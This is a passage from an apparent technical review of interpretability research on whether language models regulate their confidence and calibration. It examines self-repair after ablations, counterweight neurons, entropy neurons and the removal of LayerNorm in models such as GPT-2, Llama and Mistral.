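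Choosing the top neuron after seeing the results exaggerates its importance, because even if all 11,008 neurons changed at random, some would change by a large amount in the right direction. Comparing the neurons that restored the most with those that did the most further damage would show how much of the pattern is due to chance. The finding that the top neurons had usually been opposing the correct token is harder to explain by chance.

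These results suggest that many specialized neurons each suppress certain tokens, and do so less when earlier layers stop promoting those tokens. The results do not suggest a single neuron that always corrects confidence, which would be a good candidate for a regulator's actuator.

### Unfinished tasks

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. After discovering the role of normalization, they warned that much self-repair might be a side effect of putting a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

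They also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. A signal that a name needs copying stays in the stream until some head copies the name, so if the usual head is missing, a later one can copy it instead. To support this, they gave backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy the name. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, which is consistent with heads contributing less when their contribution is already in the stream.

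Induction heads and heads that copy information about the previous token didn't seem to be self-repaired, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also doesn't imply a set point for confidence, because the later heads would be responding to whether a task is unfinished, not to whether the model is too confident.

### Whether confidence recovers

None of these experiments tested whether entropy or calibration returns to its earlier value after an ablation. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two names, as did Gong and colleagues. McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the token the model favoured, and Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the token that actually came next. Each of these measures can recover when confidence does not. In the following example, logits are given relative to their average, and Paris is the correct answer.

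| State | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Lead of Paris over Lyon | Probability of Paris | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Logit of Paris restored | 2 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Lead over Lyon restored | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Entropy restored | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The second and third rows would each count as full self-repair in at least one study, even though the model has become much less certain. In the last row, the entropy is back to normal but the prediction is wrong. A mechanism that regulated only entropy could produce this result, and measuring the correct token's logit would show no recovery.

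The favoured token's logit is probably the closest of these measures to confidence, because a model usually becomes less certain when that logit falls. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the late suppression might have a "recalibration" effect across a wider range of tokens, but leave the question open.

McDougall and colleagues did measure entropy and calibration, although not recovery. They subtracted each head's output from the final state of GPT-2 Small and recalculated the predictions. Most heads lowered the entropy and made the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 stood out for doing the opposite. (The paper also says that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This contradicts its own plot, so the sentence probably has the direction reversed.)

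Head 10.7 therefore affects confidence, and training may have kept it for that reason. McDougall and colleagues point out that it may instead have formed to suppress naive copying, and that better calibration may be a by-product. The same uncertainty applies to neuron 11.2378, which raises entropy when GPT-2 Small copies.

### Noise and overcorrection

Self-repair is irregular, which is evidence against a set point for the measured logits. A feedback loop should leave about the same share of a disturbance whichever head caused it, and once it has settled, it shouldn't push the quantity past its original value. Rushing and Nanda found that the share varied and that recovery sometimes went past the original value. Irregular recovery is easier to explain by redundancy and fixed opposition, because each token depends on different spare components and suppressors.

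One reply is that real regulators are imprecise too. In Ashby's example, blood glucose can vary threefold within its normal range. A model also has only a few layers to correct an error, and replacing a head's output with output from unrelated text adds a further disturbance.

The choice of which token's logit to measure is another source of noise. No component has access to the next token in an existing text, so none can hold that token's logit near a set point. If the model's top prediction is wrong, a mechanism that restored the model's confidence would raise the logit of the wrong token and might lower that of the right one. The mechanism's effects would look erratic in Rushing and Nanda's measure even if it controlled entropy well.

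This reply weakens the case against a regulator of confidence. But if the correct token's logit is too indirect a measure to reveal poor regulation, its partial recovery can't be evidence for a regulator either.

Researchers could test for even imprecise regulation by ablating many different heads on the same token. For each ablation, they would calculate what the entropy would be if no later component responded and the normalization scale stayed fixed. Some ablations would raise this calculated entropy above the intact model's entropy, and others would lower it. If the model regulates its entropy, the actual values should be closer to the intact model's entropy than the calculated ones are in both cases, even if they scatter around it.

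## Whether compensation is a reaction or a fixed opposition

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to some signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu changed the strength of one signal in steps and measured the response of later components at each step. They conclude that later components already oppose the signal in the undamaged model, and that self-repair after an ablation is a release of that opposition rather than a reaction to damage.

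### The true/false task

Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For example, one statement might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and its partner in Rome. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

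The verdict margin is the average logit of the correct verdict's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average for the wrong verdict's. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models had a very large effect on this margin. Setting these core neurons to the values they take on the partner statement reduced it by 52.7% to 56.6%. Later components were free to respond during this test, but their compensation did not restore the margin to its original size.

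The researchers then searched the weights for neurons and parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They call these components directions because each writes along a fixed vector. The core neurons' output could reach 81 of the directions they selected.

### Ablations as doses

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Ahmad and colleagues measure every intervention by its distance from this midpoint:

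dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the activation the researcher imposes, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inverts it. The table gives the doses for the example neuron, assuming its average activation over the reference text is 2.5.

| Intervention | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
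|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Set to the midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation, 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero ablation, 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation more than inverts this neuron's signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, instead of removing it. Real core neurons show similar problems. Mean ablation gave an average dose of zero, but on some pairs the dose was as large as 5.1 in magnitude.

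This may explain some of the irregular self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, because replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text would give a different dose at every token. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with controlled doses, so it is unknown how much of the irregularity this explains.

### The straight-line law

To measure what a direction contributes at a given dose, the researchers replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had given the core the same dose. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the direction's contribution. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

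contribution = own + γ × dose

The first term, own, is the part that reaches the direction by routes other than the core. The slope γ gives the strength and sign of the core signal's effect on the verdict through this direction. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if it is positive.

One counterweight is neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral, which promotes the word "false". On true statements its own term is −0.404 and its slope is −0.399. In the undamaged model it contributes about −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.80, which weakens the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 the line gives −0.40, and at −1 it gives almost exactly zero. The next table compares the line with the measurements.

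| Dose | Contribution from the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

The fit fails at doses beyond −1, where the researchers push the core past any value it takes on either statement and the response eventually levels off. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

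Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for a model as a whole, because the researchers chose directions with readable links to truth and falsity.

The researchers fitted each line to three doses, +1, 0 and −1, and tested it on two new ones, +½ and −½. The lines predicted 65% of the variation at the new doses (held-out R²) in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error. However, the curvature was small, and allowing for it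 changed the slopes by less than their standard errors.

The weights alone also partly predict the size of the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely each direction's input weights line up with the core's output vector. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in Gemma and Qwen. The alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign. It also predicted how much a direction contributes in the undamaged model about as well, so it may indicate which directions matter for the verdict in general.

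Counterweights in the base versions of the four models responded in the same way. Instruction-tuning therefore didn't create this response, although it made some of the counterweights oppose the verdict more strongly.

### Counterweights in the name task

The researchers repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They varied the output of two name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, between its values for the two names. Of the ten later heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had by far the steepest slope.

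Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the same heads with a different method. They measured each head's effect on the logit difference between the names, first in the intact model and then after ablating the name movers. The change between the two measurements shows how much the head's effect depends on the name movers.

| Head | Slope in the dose experiment | Change in the head's effect after ablating the name movers |
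|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | 0.02 or less in size |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | 0.02 or less in size |

The two columns use different scales and slightly different sets of name movers, so only the order of the heads can be compared. The three heads with the steepest slopes also changed the most, in the same order. Two experiments with different interventions therefore identify the same heads as most dependent on the name movers.

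The word "counterweight" covers two kinds of behaviour. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 lower the right name's lead in the intact model, with effects of −1.25 and −0.36, and raise it after the name movers are ablated, which fits the idea of a released opposition. Head 10.2 raises the lead in both cases, by 0.05 before the ablation and 0.31 after it, so it behaves like a backup that contributes more when other heads contribute less. A negative slope cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only that a component contributes more to the answer as the core's signal weakens.

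Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until an ablation activates them. In their experiment, however, the backups' response grew as the researchers removed more name movers, which fits a graded response better than a switch. Their results are therefore compatible with the straight-line law, though the two papers describe the mechanism differently. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no link to the core in the undamaged model might still switch on after an ablation elsewhere, and their law would not describe such a component.

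### Why a straight line does not rule out feedback

A component that switches on after damage would stay at its usual level until the signal fell below some threshold, and then change quickly. The measured straight lines are strong evidence against such a switch for most directions in the true/false task, but much weaker evidence against feedback, because a regulator that responds in proportion to a deviation also produces a straight line.

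Suppose the core adds c × dose to the verdict margin q, other components add u, and a regulator with gain G pushes the margin towards a set point s. The margin is then

q = u + c × dose − G(q − s)

Solving for q gives the regulator's own output:

−G(q − s) = −[G / (1 + G)] × (u − s) − [G / (1 + G)] × c × dose

The first term doesn't depend on the dose and corresponds to *own*. The second is proportional to the dose, so the slope γ is −Gc/(1 + G). With a gain G of 4, γ is −0.8c, the same as for a fixed counterweight of −0.8.

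Opposition in the undamaged model doesn't rule out feedback. Suppose an air conditioner is already removing heat on a hot day when someone turns off the oven. It then removes less heat, which an observer could accurately describe as the release of an existing opposition, but it is still responding to the room's temperature. Whether a model's opposing component provides feedback depends on whether it responds to the quantity it affects, as the air conditioner does, or only to one upstream signal.

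The alignment between a counterweight's input weights and the core's output doesn't show whether compensation is a reaction or a fixed opposition. The core neurons promote words like "true" and suppress words like "false", or the reverse, so their output vectors probably point partly along the direction that determines the verdict. A neuron aligned with the core's output would then also respond to any other component that writes in that direction.

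Some results suggest that counterweights respond to a signal with several sources. In the models with two core neurons, changing both produced a larger response than changing either one alone, and at low doses the response was larger than the sum of the two separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues also trained a perturbation that acts on every layer and pushes the verdict towards the wrong answer. It made many of the same counterweights push towards the correct verdict. This perturbation may also have changed the core neurons, so it isn't a fully independent source of disturbance.

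In a further example, head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small had a curved response to the name movers, so it didn't follow the law. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 11.10 therefore seems to respond to something that 10.7 also changes, such as the model's running prediction. This fits the earlier finding that both heads suppress tokens the model is already predicting. Most backup heads in McDougall and colleagues' test didn't seem to track that prediction, so different counterweights probably respond to different signals.

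A direct test would separate the verdict from the core's signal. Let t be the direction in the residual stream that raises "True" relative to "False", and let w be the core's output vector.

1. Just before the counterweight's layer, add the part of t that is perpendicular to w. This changes the verdict but leaves the core's signal as it was.
2. In a separate run, add the part of w that is perpendicular to t. This changes the core's signal without directly changing the verdict.

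A counterweight that depends on the verdict should respond in the first run, and one that depends only on the core should respond in the second. The test is easiest to interpret for a neuron in the last layer, such as Mistral's neuron 8773, because no later layer can turn one change into the other.

Even a counterweight that reads the verdict might have no set point in the usual sense. If a counterweight only regulates the margin, the dose at which its contribution crosses zero indicates its set point, because the regulator's output in the equation above is zero when the margin equals s. Mistral's neuron 8773 crosses zero near a dose of −1, where the model has lost more than half its margin. Several of Llama's counterweights cross between +0.7 and −0.7, and some in the other models cross only well beyond −1. Counterweights that held the same quantity near the same set point should cross at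 about the same dose. The spread is easier to explain if each one subtracts its own fraction of whatever signal it reads.

### Two figures for normalization

Rushing and Nanda estimated that the final normalization restores about 30% of an ablated head's effect. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Two differences between the experiments account for much of the gap.

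The first difference is the intervention. Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, and normalization then enlarges everything that remains. Swapping in the value from the partner statement does not necessarily shorten the stream. At a dose of −1, normalization rescaled other components' outputs by a factor between 0.99 and 1.08. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, larger doses lengthened the stream, so normalization made those outputs smaller.

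The second difference is what the rescaling multiplies. Rushing and Nanda measured a token's whole logit, where even a slight rescaling can offset much of one head's effect. Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in a single direction's contribution, which is often small to begin with. In Llama, the contribution of neuron 8972 in layer 23 went from −0.04 in the undamaged model to +0.17 at a dose of −7. Multiplying −0.04 by the measured factor of 1.157 gives about −0.05, so normalization would have lowered the contribution slightly instead of raising it.

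The figure of 4.5% comes from a Qwen neuron, also at a dose of −7. Its contribution rose by 6.94, from −2.86 to +4.08. The rescaling factor was 0.890, which alone would have raised the contribution by 0.31, to about −2.55. Rescaling cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, because the factor is always positive. At a dose of −1, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6% of the change in any of the neurons checked. In half of the cases, the change predicted from rescaling was in the wrong direction.

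This check covered one counterweight in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. It shows that normalization did not cause the responses in the true/false task, but not that Rushing and Nanda's estimate for deleted heads was wrong. Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments that delete components still need a control with the denominator frozen.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) deleted between 4 and 64 of the components that contributed most to a prediction. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. The deletions also reduced the residual stream's norm, so part of this apparent recovery may be due to rescaling. In GPT-2, the logit could even rise after the deletion of components that had supported it.

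Oskin therefore prefers to measure the gap between the predicted token's logit and the next-highest logit. This gap stays the same when the same amount is added to both logits, but rescaling still affects it, since multiplying all the logits by 1.04 widens the gap by 4%.

### Opposition without a target

If counterweights cause much of self-repair, opposing contributions should be common in undamaged models, and Oskin found that they are. Across 18 models, the contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit were a median of seven times as large as the net increase. For example, components might add 80 and subtract 70, for a net increase of 10.

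Most of this opposition doesn't seem to target particular tokens. Oskin looked for components dedicated to suppressing a specific competitor, using pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of the pairs, the losing token still received a positive net contribution, and the opposition to it was no greater than the opposition to other tokens. It lost because the components supporting the winning token were stronger.

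The seven-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence for counterweights like those in the true/false task, because it comes from undamaged runs, which can't show whether an opposing contribution would shrink if an upstream signal weakened. Another of Oskin's results may be more relevant. In the study's main model, about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input. If part of this function subtracts a share of an incoming signal, removing the signal also removes the subtraction. The response would then follow a straight line even if no component checked the model's output.

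### From the verdict to confidence

The dose experiment provides little direct evidence about whether models regulate confidence. Its main results come from one task and one token position, the verdict after "Answer:". The verdict margin is related to confidence but doesn't measure calibration. The researchers kept only statements that the model judged correctly, so they had no errors to compare with its confidence.

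The experiment would also probably miss an entropy neuron. The researchers selected directions that strongly promote or suppress words about truth, whereas entropy neurons affect the vocabulary nearly uniformly. The measurement compares a direction's activation on a true statement with that on its false partner. If the model is equally confident about both, a neuron that tracks confidence has the same activation on both, so swapping the two values changes nothing. Its measured contribution would be close to zero at every dose, even if it responded strongly to a loss of confidence.

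To adapt the method to confidence, a researcher could weaken the evidence for the correct verdict in steps, by the same amount on both statements, and record the output entropy and each entropy neuron's activation at every step. A smooth change in activation would show that the neuron follows the model's confidence or something that varies with it. To find out which, the researcher would again have to restore the original confidence in another way.

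## What happens when entropy neurons stop working

If a model held its calibration near a set point, disabling one component that adjusts confidence should lead others to compensate. That would require several such components. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found that several of the last layers change a model's confidence after its answer is settled, so other components may be able to compensate.

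### Confidence correction in the last layers

Joshi and colleagues tested Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, mainly on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. To see how an answer forms, they used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. They then calculated accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) at every layer.

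Phi-2 has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Its accuracy on humanities questions stayed near 25%, no better than guessing, until layer 22, then rose and levelled off at about layer 26. The ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell through the last layer while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a confidence correction phase. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The phase was harder to isolate on reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose more gradually.

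A fall in calibration error across layers doesn't show that any layer detects miscalibration. Suppose layers 26 to 28 triple the lead of the favoured option on every question, and layers 29 to 31 always halve it. The ECE could rise and then fall even though every layer applies a fixed rule. The logit lens also decodes intermediate states that the model never uses as predictions, so a high ECE at layer 28 doesn't measure errors in the model's actual predictions.

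Joshi and colleagues next looked for a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the correction in Phi-2. They averaged the changes made by the last three layers, after scaling each change to length 1:

ĉ = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3, with c_i = (A_i − A_(i−1)) / ‖A_i − A_(i−1)‖

Adding a small multiple of the direction ĉ to the residual stream lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The result did not hold for Mistral or Llama 2.

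The calibration direction does not lie mainly in the null space, so it isn't just the output of entropy neurons, but it may work in a similar way. Adding any vector that barely affects the four answer letters usually lengthens the residual stream, and the final normalization then narrows the gaps between the letters' logits. In an overconfident model, this narrowing alone would lower the ECE. Comparing ĉ with random vectors of the same length would show whether its direction matters.

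The success of this intervention is also weak evidence against a set point. If adding more of the last layers' average output improves calibration, the model's own correction did not go far enough. A strong regulator would have counteracted the addition in any remaining layers.

In another test, Joshi and colleagues rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values. Accuracy stayed about the same and the ECE fluctuated only slightly, which they take as a sign that the null space contributes little to calibration. However, entropy neurons still work in this test, because they act through the final normalization, which comes before the unembedding.

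### Correction that fails with accuracy

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) used the same layer-by-layer measure on a different task. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B classified news articles from three collections as real or fake. In all nine combinations of model and collection, the ECE rose and then fell in the upper layers. The final ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.289, so the correction was almost complete in some combinations but far from complete in others.

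They then tested the models on articles that a language model had rewritten, with fake articles imitating CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones imitating tabloids. The table gives averages over four sets of rewritten articles. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, so its figures are less certain.

| Model | Collection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, original | ECE, rewritten |
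|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PolitiFact | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.120 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3 8B | LUN | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.016 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3 8B | GossipCop | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.173 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PolitiFact | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.182 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LUN | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.070 | 0.403 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GossipCop | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.289 | 0.558 |
| Mistral 7B | PolitiFact | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.075 | 0.330 |
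| Mistral 7B | LUN | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.048 | 0.302 |
| Mistral 7B | GossipCop | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.176 | 0.404 |

If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. By this estimate, confidence changed by less than 0.07 in every row and rose in five of the nine, although accuracy fell by at least 0.18. The final layers therefore did not lower confidence to match the drop in accuracy.

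A regulator that compares confidence with an internal estimate of correctness could fail in the same way if the rewriting made that estimate wrong. Some evidence supports this possibility. When Singh and colleagues compared styles, sensational and emotional rewrites raised the ECE by 0.216 to 0.404, while neutral and objective ones changed it by −0.026 to +0.100. The alarming tone may have made real articles look fake. Singh and colleagues also point out that such rewrites may be unusual enough to worsen the models' performance on any task.

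This experiment changed accuracy but barely changed confidence. A test for a set point has to change confidence while keeping the question and the answer the same.

### Removing the normalization

When an entropy neuron in the last layer fails, the rest of the network can compensate only if training changes its weights. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes an experiment that disabled entropy neurons and then continued training, so the rest of the network could adapt.

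The researchers replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a version that divides by a constant:

x → γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / σ̄ + β

Here σ̄ is the average standard deviation over many tokens, fixed at the time of replacement. Replacing all the LayerNorms at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned between replacements on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In GPT-2 Medium they started with the LayerNorms for the MLPs, then replaced those for the attention heads, and replaced the final one at step 188 of 500. The remaining 312 steps covered about 160 million tokens.

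With a constant denominator, null-space length no longer changes the logits, so entropy neurons lose their effect. Stolfo and colleagues also froze the denominator, but here the change is permanent and one constant applies to every token.

The same three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1083, 1108 and 3144) had the highest ratio of output norm to logit variance before and after the procedure, and their outputs still lay mostly in the null space. Ablating them lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3%, but had no effect after the procedure.

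That model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, down from 2.86 in the original GPT-2 Medium, and its ECE rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original ECE as 0.0019 but its 95% confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019. The ECE therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8, not the 18 that the printed value implies.

Losing three entropy neurons can explain only part of this drop in entropy. Ablating them lowered entropy by about 0.09 nats in the original model, whereas removing LayerNorm lowered it by 0.33. Some of the difference may come from weaker entropy neurons, which a constant denominator also disables, and from the three neurons' average output, which mean ablation leaves in place.

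The researchers conclude from a test on GPT-2 Small that disabled entropy neurons are not the only cause of overconfidence in the model without LayerNorm. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Small for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorms. Ablating this copy's top three entropy neurons lowered its average entropy to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, so matching the average entropy did not reproduce the predictions of the model without LayerNorm.

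### Why the overconfidence remained

Fine-tuning used the cross-entropy loss, and the final γ and β remained trainable, so the model could have lowered its overall confidence without entropy neurons. It was overconfident after hundreds of steps, which is evidence against a strong tendency to restore calibration.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how long the model was fine-tuned. GPT-2 Medium had only 312 steps to adapt after losing its final normalization, far less training than the original network received. Longer fine-tuning left the gap in loss between models with and without LayerNorm about the same, which makes it less likely that too little training was the main obstacle. However, the researchers do not report whether calibration improved during the longer runs.

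Training rewards calibration on the training text, which was OpenWebText. The researchers measured the calibration of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, on the Pile, a more varied collection. They report loss and entropy on the same passages, so readers can check whether the two are equal, as they are when no global change in confidence would lower the loss.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Loss minus entropy | ECE |
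|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

The original model was already overconfident on this text. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the growth in the gap between loss and entropy, and removing LayerNorm added only 0.005. Removing LayerNorm also raised the ECE, which depends only on the most likely token, by 0.003. By both measures, calibration worsened far less in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Medium.

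This may be because the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL normally make it more confident, in which case disabling them would not cause overconfidence. Ablating them in the original GPT-2 XL shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. (The paper says that confidence increased "rather than" decreased, but it also increased in GPT-2 Medium, so the wording is probably reversed.) Larger models could also compensate better, but that explanation is less simple.

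Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the entropy neurons. In the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Medium that kept its LayerNorms, ablating these neurons had a smaller effect than in the original, and the unembedding's null space was slightly smaller. Entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the model without LayerNorm. Because the baseline is the original rather than the fine-tuned copy, some of that fall may come from fine-tuning itself.

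To keep training stable, the researchers also added an auxiliary loss that penalized differences in length between the vectors entering the final normalization for different tokens. With a constant denominator, a model has to shorten the readable part of the stream to become less confident about one token. If a vector has a readable part of length 10 and a null-space part of length 7.5, its total length is 12.5. If the model cuts the readable part to 8, the null-space part must grow to 9.6 to keep the total the same and avoid the penalty. The penalty therefore made it harder to adjust confidence token by token, although training could still lower confidence on all tokens together through γ and β.

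Finally, the procedure removed every LayerNorm in the network, not only the last. The first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium, but stayed between about 300 and 500 in the altered model. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The researchers suspect that attention heads and MLPs now receive inputs that vary more in size, which may disrupt any effect they have on confidence.

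Removing LayerNorm also removed a limit on confidence, because the final normalization keeps the logits from growing without bound. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 nats on unfiltered text from the Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss rose only slightly, from 1.01 to 1.09. Three passages out of 10,000 caused the high average. They contained tokens, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached about 5 million nats. Normalization prevents such extremes without measuring the model's confidence.

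Even if calibration had fully recovered, that would not have shown that the network holds its confidence near a set point as it runs, because training could have restored calibration by finding new fixed weights.

### Disturbing a model midway

A more direct test would disturb an unmodified model partway through a forward pass and measure how its later layers respond. The stream's length may be a poor quantity to disturb, even though entropy neurons act through it, because a normalization step divides it out before heads and neurons receive the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each layer's computation therefore depends much more on the stream's direction than on its length.

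Suppose the stream after a middle layer has length 10 and the later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 10. If a researcher doubles the stream at the middle layer, the later layers at that position receive the same normalized input and, as a first approximation, add the same vector as before. The final state then has 20 units of early content and 10 of late content. After the final normalization, the early content is 26% larger than it would be without the doubling, and the late content is 37% smaller. Later heads and neurons can't correct the doubling because they can't detect it at their own position.

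Adding length in a single direction, by contrast, shrinks all the other components of the normalized input. If one of those components normally has a constant size, a neuron that reads it could detect the added length. Adding a vector in the effective null space is therefore a better disturbance than changing the scale.

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) scales down one token's vector at the start of the network by increasing amounts and measures how far the vectors at later layers and tokens move from their undisturbed values. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that direction, not length, determined how disturbances changed behaviour in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Disturbing the high-variance directions closest to the predicted token's direction changed the generated text immediately,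 while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later.

Later layers do shrink some disturbances. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams along the added direction shrank exponentially over later layers, so those layers must have written in the opposite direction. The two streams also became more similar in direction, but this is weaker evidence because it could happen even if the disturbance stayed the same size. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work showing that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth, and a disturbance of constant size has less and less influence on the direction of a growing vector.

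The model's output did not always recover from a disturbance. Hahami and colleagues asked factual questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A strong disturbance at layer 0 raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.22, even though the model had 31 more layers in which to remove the shift.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in undamaged models from five of the seven families they studied, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, they multiplied the earlier layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the output entirely,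 the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output, partly replacing it.

This looks like a regulator because it works in both directions, but its effect varies across parts of the signal. Along some directions, the next layer's response to one added unit was about −1, which cancels the addition. Along others, the response was about +0.5, which makes the disturbance larger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context.

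The effect also occurs in the wrong layers and models to explain calibration. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, but Joshi and colleagues found the confidence correction phase near the end. It is also absent from GPT-2, where entropy neurons have some of their clearest effects through the normalization.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test of confidence, because it measures output entropy after disturbances at early, middle and late layers. Disturbances in the middle layers changed the entropy but left the ranking of tokens largely intact, while some disturbances in late layers scrambled the ranking. Later layers therefore did not fully restore the entropy after the middle-layer disturbances. Calculating how much they did restore would also require knowing what the entropy would have been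 if those layers had not responded.

Recovery could also happen over several generated tokens. *INTRYGUE* reports that mean-ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers models generated on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. The models therefore did not return to their earlier entropy by reading their own output, although answers to such questions are usually short and give them few tokens in which to recover.

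### The missing experiment

None of these midway disturbances seems to have come with a measurement of calibration. An experiment that filled the gap could use an existing model, without fine-tuning, and ordinary text with known next tokens:

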